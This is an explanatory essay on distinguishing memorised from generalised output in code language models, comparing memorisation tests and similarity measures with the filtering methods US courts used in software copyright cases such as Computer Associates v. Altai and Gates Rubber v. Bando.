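# Telling memorised code from generalised code: court filtering methods and similarity measures

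## What a match between generated and existing code can mean

A code model is a language model trained on large amounts of source code to write or complete programs. Some of its output is identical or nearly identical to existing code. The model may have memorised that code during training, or it may have produced what any competent programmer would have written for the same task, and the output alone often fits both explanations. Courts in the United States faced a related problem in software copyright cases, and dealt with it by setting aside the standard and unavoidable parts of a program before comparing it with another. Most current tests for memorisation in code models compare whole pieces of code, including the common parts. It is an open question whether similar filtering would improve these tests.

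### How a code model writes

Developers first cut the training text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The procedure repeats this billions of times. The makers of The Stack, one of the large collections of code used for training, kept 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code out of more than 102 terabytes of raw material, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Many code models also learn to fill gaps. Developers split a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, and move the end in front of the middle, so that the model learns to predict the middle from both sides, as Pappu, Porter and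 colleagues describe in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024).

To use the model, a person gives it a prompt. In memorisation research the prompt is usually a prefix, meaning the opening of some existing piece of code, and the text that the model adds is the continuation. The model adds one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Under greedy decoding the system always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same continuation. Other settings draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write the probability of a whole continuation *y* after a prompt *p* as a product:

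P(*y* | *p*) = q(*y*₁ | *p*) × q(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × q(*y*ₗ | *p*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₗ₋₁)

Here each q is the probability of one token given everything before it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token continuation comes out about 35% of the time and a fifty-token one about 0.5% of the time. Greedy decoding would produce all fifty tokens on every run, because each is the most probable token at its position. An exact match under greedy decoding therefore doesn't show how probable other continuations were.

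### One function and the reasons for a match

Suppose a developer types the first two lines of the function below (an invented example) and a model adds the other nine. A search then finds the same eleven lines in a public repository from the training data.

```python
def load_prices(path, region):
    """Read the prices for one region from a CSV file."""
    prices = {}
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
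        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            if row["region"] != region:
                continue
            part = row["part_no_old"]
            prices[part] = float(row["price"]) * 1.0725
    prices["KX-31499"] = None  # discontinued, ask Doreen
    return prices
```

The function reads a table of spare parts and returns the price of each part in one region.

Some of the match comes from the rules and conventions of the language. Python's grammar requires `in` after `for row`, a colon at the end of each `with`, `for` and `if` line, and a closing bracket for every open one. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 47 such conventions, drawn from Python's official reference. Its test of whether a model had trained on a given function leaves out the tokens that follow from these conventions, because those tokens do not reflect individual authorship.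 Some of the listed conventions are likely but optional, such as `as` after the name of an imported module.

An interface can force a match in the same way. `csv.DictReader` is the standard library's name for a tool that reads tables, and programmers who follow the library's documentation open the file with `newline=""`. Matching column names are harder to interpret. A programmer has to write `part_no_old` if the data file uses that name, since the program fails otherwise. The model had no access to the file, so it could have guessed `price` but hardly `part_no_old`. A match on `part_no_old` is therefore fair evidence that this code, or other code for the same file, was in the training data, even though the human author had no choice about the name.

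The obvious efficient solution also explains part of the match. The function goes through the file once, skips the rows it does not need and stores the prices in a dictionary, which finds an entry without searching through the others. Two programmers working independently would probably both do this. Common idiom explains other similarities. Many programmers call an open file `f`, or start with an empty dictionary, fill it in a loop and return it, although nothing requires them to.

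Other parts come from the prompt. `path` and `region` appear in the first line, and `prices` is half of the function's name. Because code often repeats names, Pappu and colleagues excluded examples whose expected continuation closely resembled the prompt, as well as continuations of fewer than ten tokens. In their simplest example, the prompt ends in `range(10`. The best continuation is a closing bracket, and nobody can tell whether the model memorised it. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the whole text and asks the model to repeat it. When Cooper and colleagues tried this with 3,000 passages that were in the training data and 3,000 passages that were not, OLMo 2 32B Instruct reproduced both at the same rate.

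That leaves the multiplier, the part number and the comment. Many unrelated programs contain the multiplier 1.0725 because California's statewide sales tax is 7.25%. The part number `KX-31499` and the mention of Doreen in the comment have no such explanation. A model that writes them after this prompt has almost certainly drawn on this function or a copy of it.

Matches on ordinary choices can also add up. The author skipped unwanted rows with `continue`, where others would have put the wanted ones inside the `if`, and gave the part number its own variable before using it. Ten independent choices between two equally likely options would give 1,024 combinations, each equally likely. Real options are not equally likely, and the choices are not independent, since code that begins in one style tends to continue in it. A chance match is therefore more likely than 1 in 1,024. Even so, a long match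 made up entirely of common pieces is less likely to be chance than a match on any one of them.

### Memorisation, generalisation and extraction

Memorisation means that a model holds information about particular training code beyond what general programming skill would supply. Generalisation means producing suitable code from patterns learned across many examples, without needing any particular one. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between information about a specific dataset and information about the process that generates such data. The paper gives the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that later outputs those digits may have stored them or done the arithmetic.

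Extraction means prompting a model to output training material it has memorised, so it is narrower than memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

A model can also reproduce training text that it has not memorised. In another of their experiments, OLMo 2 32B completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. The rate was about 1.84% for comparable passages written after training ended, which the model could not have memorised, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions reflected predictable text rather than memorisation. With fifty tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Code has a stricter grammar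 and more repetition than encyclopaedia prose, so short matches in code are probably even weaker evidence of memorisation.

A match also doesn't require an exact copy in the training data. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, deleted the sequences that the models had completed word for word from the training data, and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping passages left in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. Cooper and colleagues object that a model trained on a near-duplicate has still trained on the content. This objection is strong for code, because programmers often copy files between projects and change a line or two. It doesn't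 apply to the counting sequences, because a model can continue them without any stored copy.

A model can memorise code that it could also produce by generalising. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, gave six code models further training on 25 recent Python projects and found that the models memorised frequent and highly predictable snippets most. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, completes many licence notices and other boilerplate word for word. A line such as `with open(path) as f:` occurs so often that a model could both store it as a fixed string and assemble it from what it has learned about Python, so there may be no single answer to whether the model memorised or derived it.

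Researchers have tried to sort such cases by looking inside the model. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided reproduced sequences into heavily duplicated ones, ones that continue a template, and a remainder. The code in that remainder also consisted largely of templates, though less regular ones. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, used a simpler split. A "guess" is a sequence whose prefix largely determines the rest, and "recall" is everything else that the model reproduces exactly. They trained a classifier on the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each token influences the others. It separated guesses, recalls and non-memorised text with a score of at least 89% in every class, whereas the older categories scored only 64.7% in their weakest class. This is good evidence that predictable and unpredictable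 matches arise differently inside the model, at least in the one model family they examined. But Dentan and colleagues count guesses as memorised, and they describe word-for-word memorisation as deeply entangled with general language ability. A test that uses only outputs may be able to find the cases where general skill would not have been enough, which is why some researchers compare a model with a second one that did not train on the code in question.

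### Why the difference matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring ability, and a model that has memorised the answers gets a score that overstates what it can do on new work. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with a human-written fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2 received a task number and a hint about a database query "when username is None", and answered with the line `if username is None or password is None`. Half of that line follows from the hint, and a careful programmer might well add the other half. The model also named the right class and method, which is better evidence of memorisation because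 the hint contained neither.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* for a different reason: it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Suspicions of memorisation can also turn out to be poorly supported. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the inputs of eight code models and measured how much performance fell. It fell unexpectedly little on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of having leaked into training data. This is only indirect evidence against memorisation, because the method assumes that models relying on memorised answers do worse when the input changes slightly.

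A second concern is that a model can repeat secrets from its training data. Public repositories contain passwords and personal identifiers, as *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) points out. A model that outputs someone else's random access key has almost certainly memorised it, because programming skill can't produce one. Memorised proprietary logic is harder to recognise, because the generated code can look different from the original and still behave the same way. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training function with fixed values for particular cities. Given the function's opening, OLMo-3-32B wrote a function with a quite different structure that behaved identically on 80% of the test inputs. An earlier version of the model, from before the training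 stage that included the function, matched on none.

For ordinary users, a match can mean that the generated code is subject to a licence. Permissive open-source licences mostly require attribution, while the GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a program built on the code to release the source on the same terms. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) gives the example of the video game Quake, whose code is under the GPL. A person who receives part of that code from a model without attribution may break the licence unknowingly. Keeping such code out of the training data is difficult because people republish it under the wrong licence. Several tools therefore look for the origin of code after it is generated. *CodeGenLink* (2025) searches the web for it, and the system in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated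 Code Snippets* (2026) retrieves the 100 most similar snippets from the training set. However, copyright restricts only copying, and a routine function will closely resemble many others by coincidence.

### Ways of measuring likeness

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and n-gram measures count the runs that two texts share. A small *n* picks up idioms that everyone uses, while a large one misses copies with renamed variables. Developers have not settled on a value. Liu and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens and GPT-4's developers looked for shared runs of 50 characters.

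An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a piece of code so that similar pieces get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embeddings can detect similarity even when the names in the code have been changed. They may also give similar vectors to two price-loading functions whose authors never saw each other's work.

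Likeness between programs comes in degrees, and Meeus and colleagues use a standard division into four types of clone:

- Type 1 copies are identical except for spacing and comments. A type 1 copy of `load_prices` could lack the remark about Doreen, one of the most telling things in it.
- Type 2 copies have new names, for example `table` for `prices`.
- Type 3 copies have changed, added or missing statements, such as an extra line that rounds each price.
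- Type 4 clones do the same job with differently written code. Here the text may show almost no overlap, though `KX-31499` would survive if the behaviour is really the same.

Any measure needs a threshold above which a match counts as memorised, and two rates describe how well the resulting test works. The true-positive rate is the share of memorised outputs that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-memorised outputs that it flags. When memorisation is rare, even a test with a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms relative to correct flags. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are memorised, a test with a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 14 memorised outputs and about 10 non-memorised ones.

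An n-gram count gives `csv.DictReader` and `KX-31499` much the same weight, and an embedding blends both into a single vector, but a programmer reading the function would treat them very differently. This leaves open which similarities should count as evidence of memorisation and how to tell whether a rule for choosing them is right.

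## How a court filtered code before comparing it

The best-known US method for filtering code before comparing it is the abstraction-filtration-comparison test. Judge Walker (1992) set it out for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, a copyright dispute over mainframe software. He told trial courts to break the older program into levels of abstraction, remove whatever copyright does not protect, and compare only the remainder with the newer program.

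### The copied program and its replacement

Computer Associates sold a program called CA-SCHEDULER, which controlled when an IBM mainframe ran each of its tasks. IBM offered three operating systems for these machines, and a program written for one would not run on another without changes. Computer Associates therefore designed CA-SCHEDULER to send all its operating system requests through one component, ADAPTER, which translated them for whichever system the customer had.

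Altai, a much smaller competitor, sold a scheduler called ZEKE that ran on only one of the three systems. In late 1983 it decided to produce a version for a second system. ZEKE's programmer, James Williams, recruited his old friend Claude Arney, who had worked on ADAPTER at Computer Associates. Arney left in January 1984 and took copies of ADAPTER's source code with him, although he had signed agreements not to. Williams had expected to change about 30% of ZEKE. Arney persuaded him to build a separate translating component instead, without mentioning that the idea came from ADAPTER. Arney finished the component, OSCAR, in four months, copying about 30% of its code from ADAPTER without anyone else at Altai knowing.

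Computer Associates learned of the copying in July 1988 and sued in August. Altai then questioned Arney, who admitted it, and began a rewrite. The trial judge described Altai's precautions in *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc* (Pratt, 1991). Altai locked the ADAPTER code away and excluded Arney from the work. Eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR wrote the new code. They were not allowed to see the old version, OSCAR 3.4, or to talk to Arney. Williams gave each of them short descriptions of the operating-system services that ZEKE needed, working mainly from ZEKE itself. The new version, OSCAR 3.5, took about six months of work. Williams was the one weak point in the separation, because he had gone through OSCAR with Arney to find the copied parts. Computer Associates argued that he could have passed on what he learned about ADAPTER.

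Altai conceded that OSCAR 3.4 infringed copyright, so Pratt had only to set the damages for it. Computer Associates' expert put them at almost $14 million and Altai's at $115,000. Pratt accepted neither figure. He wrote that the number of copied lines does not necessarily show what the copied material is worth, and he estimated its value instead. He attributed a third of OSCAR's value to the copied part and a third of the value of Altai's products to OSCAR, so the copied part accounted for a ninth of the products' value. A ninth of the $2.5 million that Computer Associates would have earned from the lost sales came to $277,777. He added a third of Altai's $260,000 profit, or $86,667, for a total of $364,444.

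The appeal concerned OSCAR 3.5, which retained almost none of ADAPTER's code. Computer Associates argued that Altai had still kept ADAPTER's structure: how the program was divided into parts, how the parts exchanged information, and which services they requested from the operating system. Lawyers call such features non-literal because a programmer can copy them without copying any text.

### The broader rule in Whelan

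A decision from another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, supported Computer Associates' position. In *Whelan Associates Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc., et al*, Judge Becker (1986) considered two programs for running a dental laboratory. Elaine Whelan had written the first, Dentalab, for Rand Jaslow's family business, which later helped to sell it. Jaslow then wrote the second, Dentcom, for smaller computers in a different programming language.

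An expert for Whelan's company testified that Dentcom was not a translation of Dentalab, but that most of the file structures and the screen outputs were virtually identical. He also found that five important routines, including invoicing and the end-of-month procedure, worked almost identically. Jaslow's expert found substantial differences in style, algorithms and data structures, but conceded that the programs had "overall structural similarities". The trial court found infringement, and Becker upheld the finding.

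Becker started from the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. He treated the program's purpose as its idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. Dentalab's purpose was to run a dental laboratory efficiently. A programmer could do that in many ways, so almost the whole detailed design counted as expression. Becker also observed that writing the code is a comparatively small part of the cost of a program, and that most of the work goes into design, testing and maintenance. If copyright covered only the text, competitors could take the results of most of that work.

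The `load_prices` function shows how broad this rule is. Its purpose is to get one region's prices from a file, which does not require a loop, since a data-analysis library could do it in two or three lines. The loop, the dictionary and the check on the region would all be expression, even though most Python programmers would write something similar.

Pratt and Walker both rejected the rule. They agreed with *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, that the rule wrongly assumes a program contains only one idea, when each routine has its own purpose and therefore its own idea. Randall Davis, an MIT computer scientist whom Pratt had appointed as the court's expert, objected that a program is both a text and a behaviour, and that its routines need not run in the order they appear in the text. He called Becker's treatment of "structure", "sequence" and "organization" as synonyms "exactly wrong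 technically".

Computer Associates also argued that companies would invest less in software if copyright did not protect its design. Walker replied that hard work alone does not create a copyright, as the Supreme Court had ruled in 1991. He expected his test to narrow protection and thought the law required this.

### Abstraction: from the code back to the purpose

Walker took the first step from a 1930 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a play. Hand had observed that people can describe any work in more and more general terms by leaving out detail, until they have only a statement of what it is about. At some point the description becomes too general for copyright to protect, but Hand wrote, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

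Programmers usually settle a program's purpose, divide it into tasks, design a module for each task and then write the code. A judge who applies the test retraces these steps in reverse, starting from the code. At the lowest level, the program is a set of individual instructions. At the next level, the judge replaces the instructions in each module with a statement of what the module does. At higher levels, a single statement covers a group of modules, and at the top only the program's overall purpose remains.

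Suppose `load_prices` belongs to a program that prints quotations for customers. At the lowest level, the function is its eleven lines of code. One level up, it reads a table, keeps the rows for one region, adds tax and marks one part as discontinued. Above that, it supplies prices to the rest of the program. The top level describes only a program that prints quotations.

The levels matter because two programs can differ in every line and still match at a higher level, as Dentalab and Dentcom did. Some design decisions are hard to see in any single line. For example, `load_prices` adds the tax while reading the file, but the program could have added it while printing the quotation. A competitor's program that copied this arrangement in another language would share no text with the original.

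### Filtration: what the judge removes

At each level, the judge then removes the elements that copyright does not protect. Pratt had filtered the newer program, OSCAR, but Walker specified that judges should filter the older one, ADAPTER. Walker reasoned that filtering material found only in the newer program wastes time, because it has no bearing on whether anyone copied the older one. Walker added that a judge who starts from the newer program may overlook a small borrowing that was vital to the older one.

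The first of Walker's three grounds for removal is efficiency. It comes from the doctrine of merger, which has its roots in an 1879 Supreme Court case about a book that explained a bookkeeping system. The Court held that copyright in the book did not cover the blank forms it contained, because anyone who used the system needed forms of that kind. Later courts generalised this into a rule that where there is essentially only one way to express an idea, the expression merges with the idea and anyone may copy it. Walker applied the rule to programs, reasoning that there may in theory be countless ways to write a routine, but the need for efficiency may leave only one or two that are practical. The judge therefore has to decide whether a particular set of modules is necessary to carry out its part of the process efficiently.

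Searching a sorted list is a simple example. To find a name among a million entries, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. This takes about 20 steps, while checking the entries one by one can take a million. Programmers who need speed and have only a sorted list usually choose this method, and their code usually tracks a lower end, an upper end and a middle.

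Walker gave two reasons for merger. First, if copyright covered the only efficient way to implement an idea, the copyright owner would have a monopoly on the idea itself. Second, programmers all aim for efficiency, so several may arrive at the same design independently. A shared efficient structure is therefore "not particularly probative of copying", and Walker told judges to disregard it.

The second ground for removal covers elements that external factors dictate. Copyright lawyers know this doctrine as scènes à faire, a French term for the scenes that a certain kind of story has to include. Walker's example was a group of works about the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937. They shared beer halls and Nazi greetings, but these were standard in any treatment of the period and did not show infringement. For programs he took a list of five factors from the Nimmer treatise.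 The code examples below are not from the opinion:

- The mechanical specifications of the computer. To switch on a light on a particular circuit board, a program has to write to the memory address that the manufacturer connected to it, such as `0x40020014`.
- Compatibility with other programs. The column name `part_no_old` in `load_prices` falls under this factor if another program produces the price file.
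- Computer manufacturers' design standards. Apple's standard shortcut for quitting a Mac program is Command-Q, so many Mac programs contain a menu item with `keyEquivalent: "q"`.
- The demands of the industry that the program serves. The sales-tax multiplier `1.0725` is an example.
- Widely accepted programming practices. Python programmers commonly open a file with `with open(path) as f:`, which closes it again even if an error occurs.

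Earlier courts had used several of these factors. One found that the cotton market dictated many of the similarities between two programs for cotton traders. Another refused to protect four modules of a teleprompter program because any such program would contain them.

Some of these factors constrain a programmer more than others. A program with the wrong memory address or column name does not work, so the programmer has no choice. A widely accepted practice, such as a common way of opening a file, only makes one choice more likely, because the programmer could do it differently. The fifth factor therefore covers far more code than the others, and how much it covers depends on how common a practice has to be before a judge calls it accepted.

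The third ground is that the material is in the public domain. Walker saw no reason to treat programs differently from other works, so he included elements that had entered the public domain through open exchanges of software. He also cited a ruling that nobody can claim copyright in expression that is commonplace in the software industry. Posting code on a public website does not by itself put it in the public domain. Most open-source code is not, because its authors keep their copyright and grant a licence. A routine that a US government employee wrote as part of the job is usually in the public domain, because federal copyright does not cover such works.

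### Comparison, and the result for OSCAR 3.5

Walker called the residue left after filtration the "golden nugget". The judge compares it with the newer program to see whether the defendant copied any of it. The judge also weighs how important the copied part is to the older program as a whole, and Walker set no percentage that must be copied. A short passage can therefore be enough if the older program depends on it, while a longer one may be too trivial to matter.

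Computer Associates relied on similarities of five kinds. Two of them need explaining. A parameter list sets out the information that a routine receives and returns. For `load_prices`, that is a path and a region going in and a dictionary of prices coming out. A macro is a single instruction that sets off a whole sequence of operations. Davis gave each kind of similarity a number for its relative importance, and Pratt used these numbers in his decision:

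| Element | Davis's weight | Finding for ADAPTER and OSCAR 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,000 | No similarity, since Altai had rewritten it |
| Parameter lists | 100 | A few similar to protected elements at most; similarity not proved |
| Macros | 100 | The same as for parameter lists |
| List of services | 1 | Considerable overlap, largely dictated by other programs |
| Organisation chart | Nil | Similar, but simple and obvious |

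The code was easy to assess because virtually no line of OSCAR 3.5 was identical to a line of ADAPTER. Code made up 83% of the total weight.

The parameter lists and macros were harder to judge. Pratt saw some evidence from which one might infer copying, but ADAPTER and OSCAR both had to pass requests from a scheduler to an IBM operating system. IBM had published the required form of these requests for programmers to use, and the schedulers determined which requests to make. Many of the similarities followed from this. Davis could not tell whether the others resulted from any significant copying, even after asking both sides' experts for more evidence. Computer Associates had the burden of proof, so it lost on this point. Pratt added that even if the evidence was read as favourably as possible to Computer Associates, only a few lists and macros resembled protected parts of ADAPTER. Walker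 agreed, and thought those few contributed too little to the whole program to justify a finding of infringement.

The two lists of services overlapped considerably, but the operating system and the scheduler largely determined what had to be on them. The court gave no weight to the organisation charts, which show the overall arrangement of the modules, because anyone familiar with what the programs did would have found them obvious. Computer Associates objected that copyright protects obvious expression too. Walker answered that "obvious" here meant that the arrangement followed from the task rather than the author's creativity, which restates the scènes à faire doctrine.

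At the end nothing was left that could support a finding of infringement, and Walker upheld Pratt's decision on OSCAR 3.5. His ruling supports the method more strongly than it supports each finding, because an appeals court can set aside a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. The findings also differ in strength, because Pratt had positive evidence that the programs' code was different but only a lack of proof that some of the parameter lists and macros were similar.

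### Protection and origin

Walker designed the test to assess non-literal similarity and to decide what copyright protects, whereas a researcher who studies memorisation wants to know where code came from. The facts of the case show how different these two questions can be.

Neither judge filtered the lines that Arney copied. Altai had admitted the copying in OSCAR 3.4, so they didn't need to break that version into levels or remove anything from it. They filtered only OSCAR 3.5, and Pratt found that its programmers had made no use of ADAPTER's code. The test therefore cleared one program, which was probably not copied. A test that cleared every program would have given the same result, so the case does not show how often filtering would miss real copying.

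Arney had taken the idea of a separate translating component from ADAPTER, his old employer's program, and Altai kept that component when it rewrote OSCAR as version 3.5. This makes no difference for copyright, because anyone may use an idea, but a finding that no part of OSCAR 3.5 came from ADAPTER would have been wrong.

Computer Associates had also sued over trade secrets, and trade-secret law can cover ideas and methods that copyright does not protect. Pratt had dismissed that claim because he held that federal copyright law displaced it, but in an amended opinion of December 1992 Walker sent it back for a new decision. He wrote that OSCAR 3.5 contained no expression protected by copyright but might still embody many of the secrets that Arney had brought with him. Walker acknowledged that it may seem strange for someone who has benefited from illicitly obtained material to escape a copyright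 suit almost unharmed. He accepted that outcome because he wanted unprotected technical material to stay available to other programmers as "building blocks".

The same gap appears in `load_prices`. Suppose a competitor's program contained the identical function and a judge applied the test. The judge would probably filter out the loop and the dictionary as accepted practice, the tax rate as an industry requirement, and `part_no_old` as a matter of compatibility. The line about part `KX-31499` would be the best evidence of copying, but it records the fact that the company no longer sells the part, and copyright does not protect facts. The only original wording is "ask Doreen", which is too short to protect. The judge could end up with no residue, even though the copying was plain. Courts avoid part of this problem by considering whether someone copied separately from whether the copied material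 was protected.

Parts of the filter are relevant to where code came from. Walker's argument that independent programmers converge on efficient designs is about evidence, so it would hold even if copyright did not exist. The argument also applies to most of the external factors, though not to a fact about one company's stock, since two programmers who face the same hardware or file format will write some of the same code.

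### What the opinion leaves open

The test has three steps but gives little guidance on how to carry them out. The first difficulty is defining the levels. Walker quoted a description in which each level is a more general account of the one below, from instructions to modules to the overall purpose. He then approved Pratt's list, which runs from object code (the binary form that the computer executes) through source code, parameter lists and required services to a general outline. The two schemes differ, because a parameter list is part of the source code, not a summary of it. Walker called Pratt's list "workable" for this case and said that other cases might need a more detailed breakdown, but he gave no rule for choosing one.

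Filtration raises similar problems. Merger applies when efficiency leaves one or two practical options, and Walker did not say what happens with four or five. Efficiency can also mean saving time, memory or the programmer's effort, and the best design for one may be poor for another. Walker also didn't say how widely programmers have to accept a practice. He allowed trial judges to rely on expert witnesses because most judges and jurors can't read code, and this leaves much of the filtering to an expert's judgement. Neither opinion cites a count of how many other programs used similar macros or parameter lists, though Davis was evidently careful. Davis's weights of 1,000, 100 and 1 were also estimates, and another expert could have chosen different ones.

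Filtering can also miss an unusual combination of ordinary choices, because a judge who removes the choices one at a time may be left with nothing. Examining the code at several levels partly solves this, since an arrangement of common pieces can reappear as an element at a higher level. Walker did not explain when a judge should keep such an arrangement after removing everything in it.

Walker wrote that the limits of protection for non-literal structure were "not completely clear" and that he trusted future cases to define them better. In his view, many of the decisions so far had tried to apply copyright law to software it did not suit, and he suggested that patents might suit software better. He also let trial courts modify the three steps where the technology did not allow them to be applied literally.

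## Later cases on filtering and on proving that copying took place

Several federal appeals courts adopted Walker's three steps, but filtering settles only part of a copyright claim. The owner of a program has to prove that the defendant copied from it, and that the copied material is protected and important enough to matter. Proof of copying bears most on memorisation because it concerns where the code came from. Courts can use material as evidence of copying even if they later filter it out.

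### Evidence of copying in Gates Rubber

In *Gates Rubber Company v. Bando Chemical Industries, Limited*, Ebel (1993) explained how the two parts of a claim fit together. He wrote for the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado and five nearby states.

Gates Rubber made belts for industrial machinery. Choosing a belt required a complicated calculation, and engineers who did it themselves often reached different results. Gates therefore wrote a program for its sales staff, Design Flex, which combined published formulas with constants Gates had derived from its own tests. In 1988 a competitor, Bando, hired Steven Piderit, who had access to Design Flex while at Gates, and assigned him to write a similar program. Piderit said he was the sole author of that program, Chauffeur. There was evidence that he had brought a copy of Design Flex with him.

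Direct proof of copying is rare, so owners usually show that the defendant had access to the program and that the two programs share similarities that suggest copying. Ebel described a trade-off in which strong proof of access lowers the similarity a court needs to see, and high similarity can allow a court to infer access. Access alone is never enough to prove copying. Similarity is called striking when it makes independent creation implausible. The defendant can reply with evidence of independent work. Piderit did so, but the trial judge did not believe him.

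Some similarities are stronger evidence of copying than others, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 90% of copies of a program would keep a certain bug, and that one in 1,000 independently written programs would have the same bug. Finding it in the defendant's program multiplies the odds of copying by 900. An idiom that appears in 95% of copies and 80% of independent programs multiplies them by only about 1.2. If the evidence of access had put the odds at 1 to 10, the bug would raise them to 90 to 1, while the idiom would raise them only to about 1 to 8.

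The trade-off between access and similarity does not carry over easily to code models. Piderit's access to Design Flex was informative because few outsiders had it. A model trained on millions of public projects has had access to all of them, including many that resemble its output by chance. Proof that a particular project was in the training data does little to distinguish it from the others, and lowering the similarity threshold on that basis would produce more false alarms.

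Ebel also held that unprotected elements can help to prove copying. A court that removes them first, he wrote, "deprives itself of the use of probative, and potentially essential, information". He suggested that it will often help to compare the two programs whole before filtering, because this may reveal a pattern of copying that is not obvious in the separate parts. Courts still have to filter afterwards to decide whether the defendant infringed. Ebel did not insist on this order, because in some cases protection is easier to settle than copying.

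Gates's constants show how an element can be evidence of copying without being protected by copyright. The trial judge had treated them as central to the dispute. Gates argued that it had spent thousands of hours on tests and its engineers had chosen the figure that best represented each set of results. Ebel replied that the constants recorded physical facts about belts, which copyright does not protect, and that the trial judge should have filtered them out. But they were also trade secrets, so their presence in Chauffeur was "strong evidence" of copying. The part number `KX-31499` in `load_prices` is a similar case.

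### Shared errors and false entries

The experts in *Gates Rubber* found two errors that the programs shared. Both programs recognised that a maximum distance cannot be smaller than the corresponding minimum, but attempted the calculation anyway. Both also jumped to the wrong menu if the cursor was on a certain character during one of the input steps.

Courts have often treated shared errors as strong evidence of copying because the task gives independent programmers no reason to make them. Two unrelated programs may well share the correct tax multiplier, `1.0725`, but if both contain `1.0752`, copying is a much better explanation. Ebel noted, however, that one expert had testified that the errors in Design Flex and Chauffeur came from different sources. Two programs can show the same fault for different reasons, so an examiner has to look at the code that produces it.

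Some publishers plant false entries to catch copiers. In *Feist v. Rural*, the 1991 Supreme Court ruling that Walker had followed on the question of hard work, four of the copied telephone listings were fictitious ones that Rural had inserted into its directory. They exposed the copying, but Rural still lost because its listings were facts in alphabetical order. Shared errors can also help to prove copying in software cases, but Ebel held that this alone does not make them protected.

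### Six levels of abstraction

Ebel also gave courts a more definite list of levels than Walker had. The table shows these levels for the invented program that prints quotations and contains `load_prices`.

| Level | In the quotation program | Ebel's view of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Printing quotations for customers | Never protected |
| Structure or architecture | Loading prices, then calculating and printing a quotation | Depends on the program |
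| Modules | The part that supplies prices | Basic purpose almost never protected |
| Algorithms and data structures | One pass through the file, with prices in a dictionary | Unprotected where they amount to a process |
| Source code | The text of `load_prices` and the other functions | Almost always protected, unless merger or scènes à faire applies |
| Object code | The same functions in binary form | The same as for source code |

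Ebel did not make the list a strict method and expected experts to adapt it to each program. The trial judge had listed ten copied elements as protected, among them "menus", "data flow" and "fundamental tasks", without defining them clearly, and Ebel could not tell exactly what several of these terms meant. He set aside the finding of infringement and sent the copyright claim back for proper filtering, but upheld the ruling that Bando had misappropriated trade secrets. Bando had not challenged the finding that Chauffeur was copied.

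### Who has to show that an element is standard

A court can remove an element as standard only if someone shows that the element is standard. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, dealt with this in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife, which sells software that produces life-insurance quotes, accused competitors of using its code on their websites.

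Tushnet (2020), a law professor, reported on her blog that the court required the defendant to prove that particular material is unprotected. The court reasoned that an owner cannot reasonably put the whole public domain into evidence to show that her work was new, or every standard technique in the industry to show that hers was different. Tushnet objected that the court seemed to confuse the burden of producing evidence with the burden of proof. For example, a defendant could have to name the standard technique while the owner still had to persuade the court that her code was original.

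*Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* returned after a new trial, and Brasher (2024) agreed with the trial judge's decision to filter out three elements. He considered the variable name `BirthYear` too obvious to be original. A witness had described camel case, which joins capitalised words as in `BirthYear`, as an industry standard. Brasher applied merger to radio buttons, the small circles used to pick one option from a list, because the only practical alternative was a dropdown menu.

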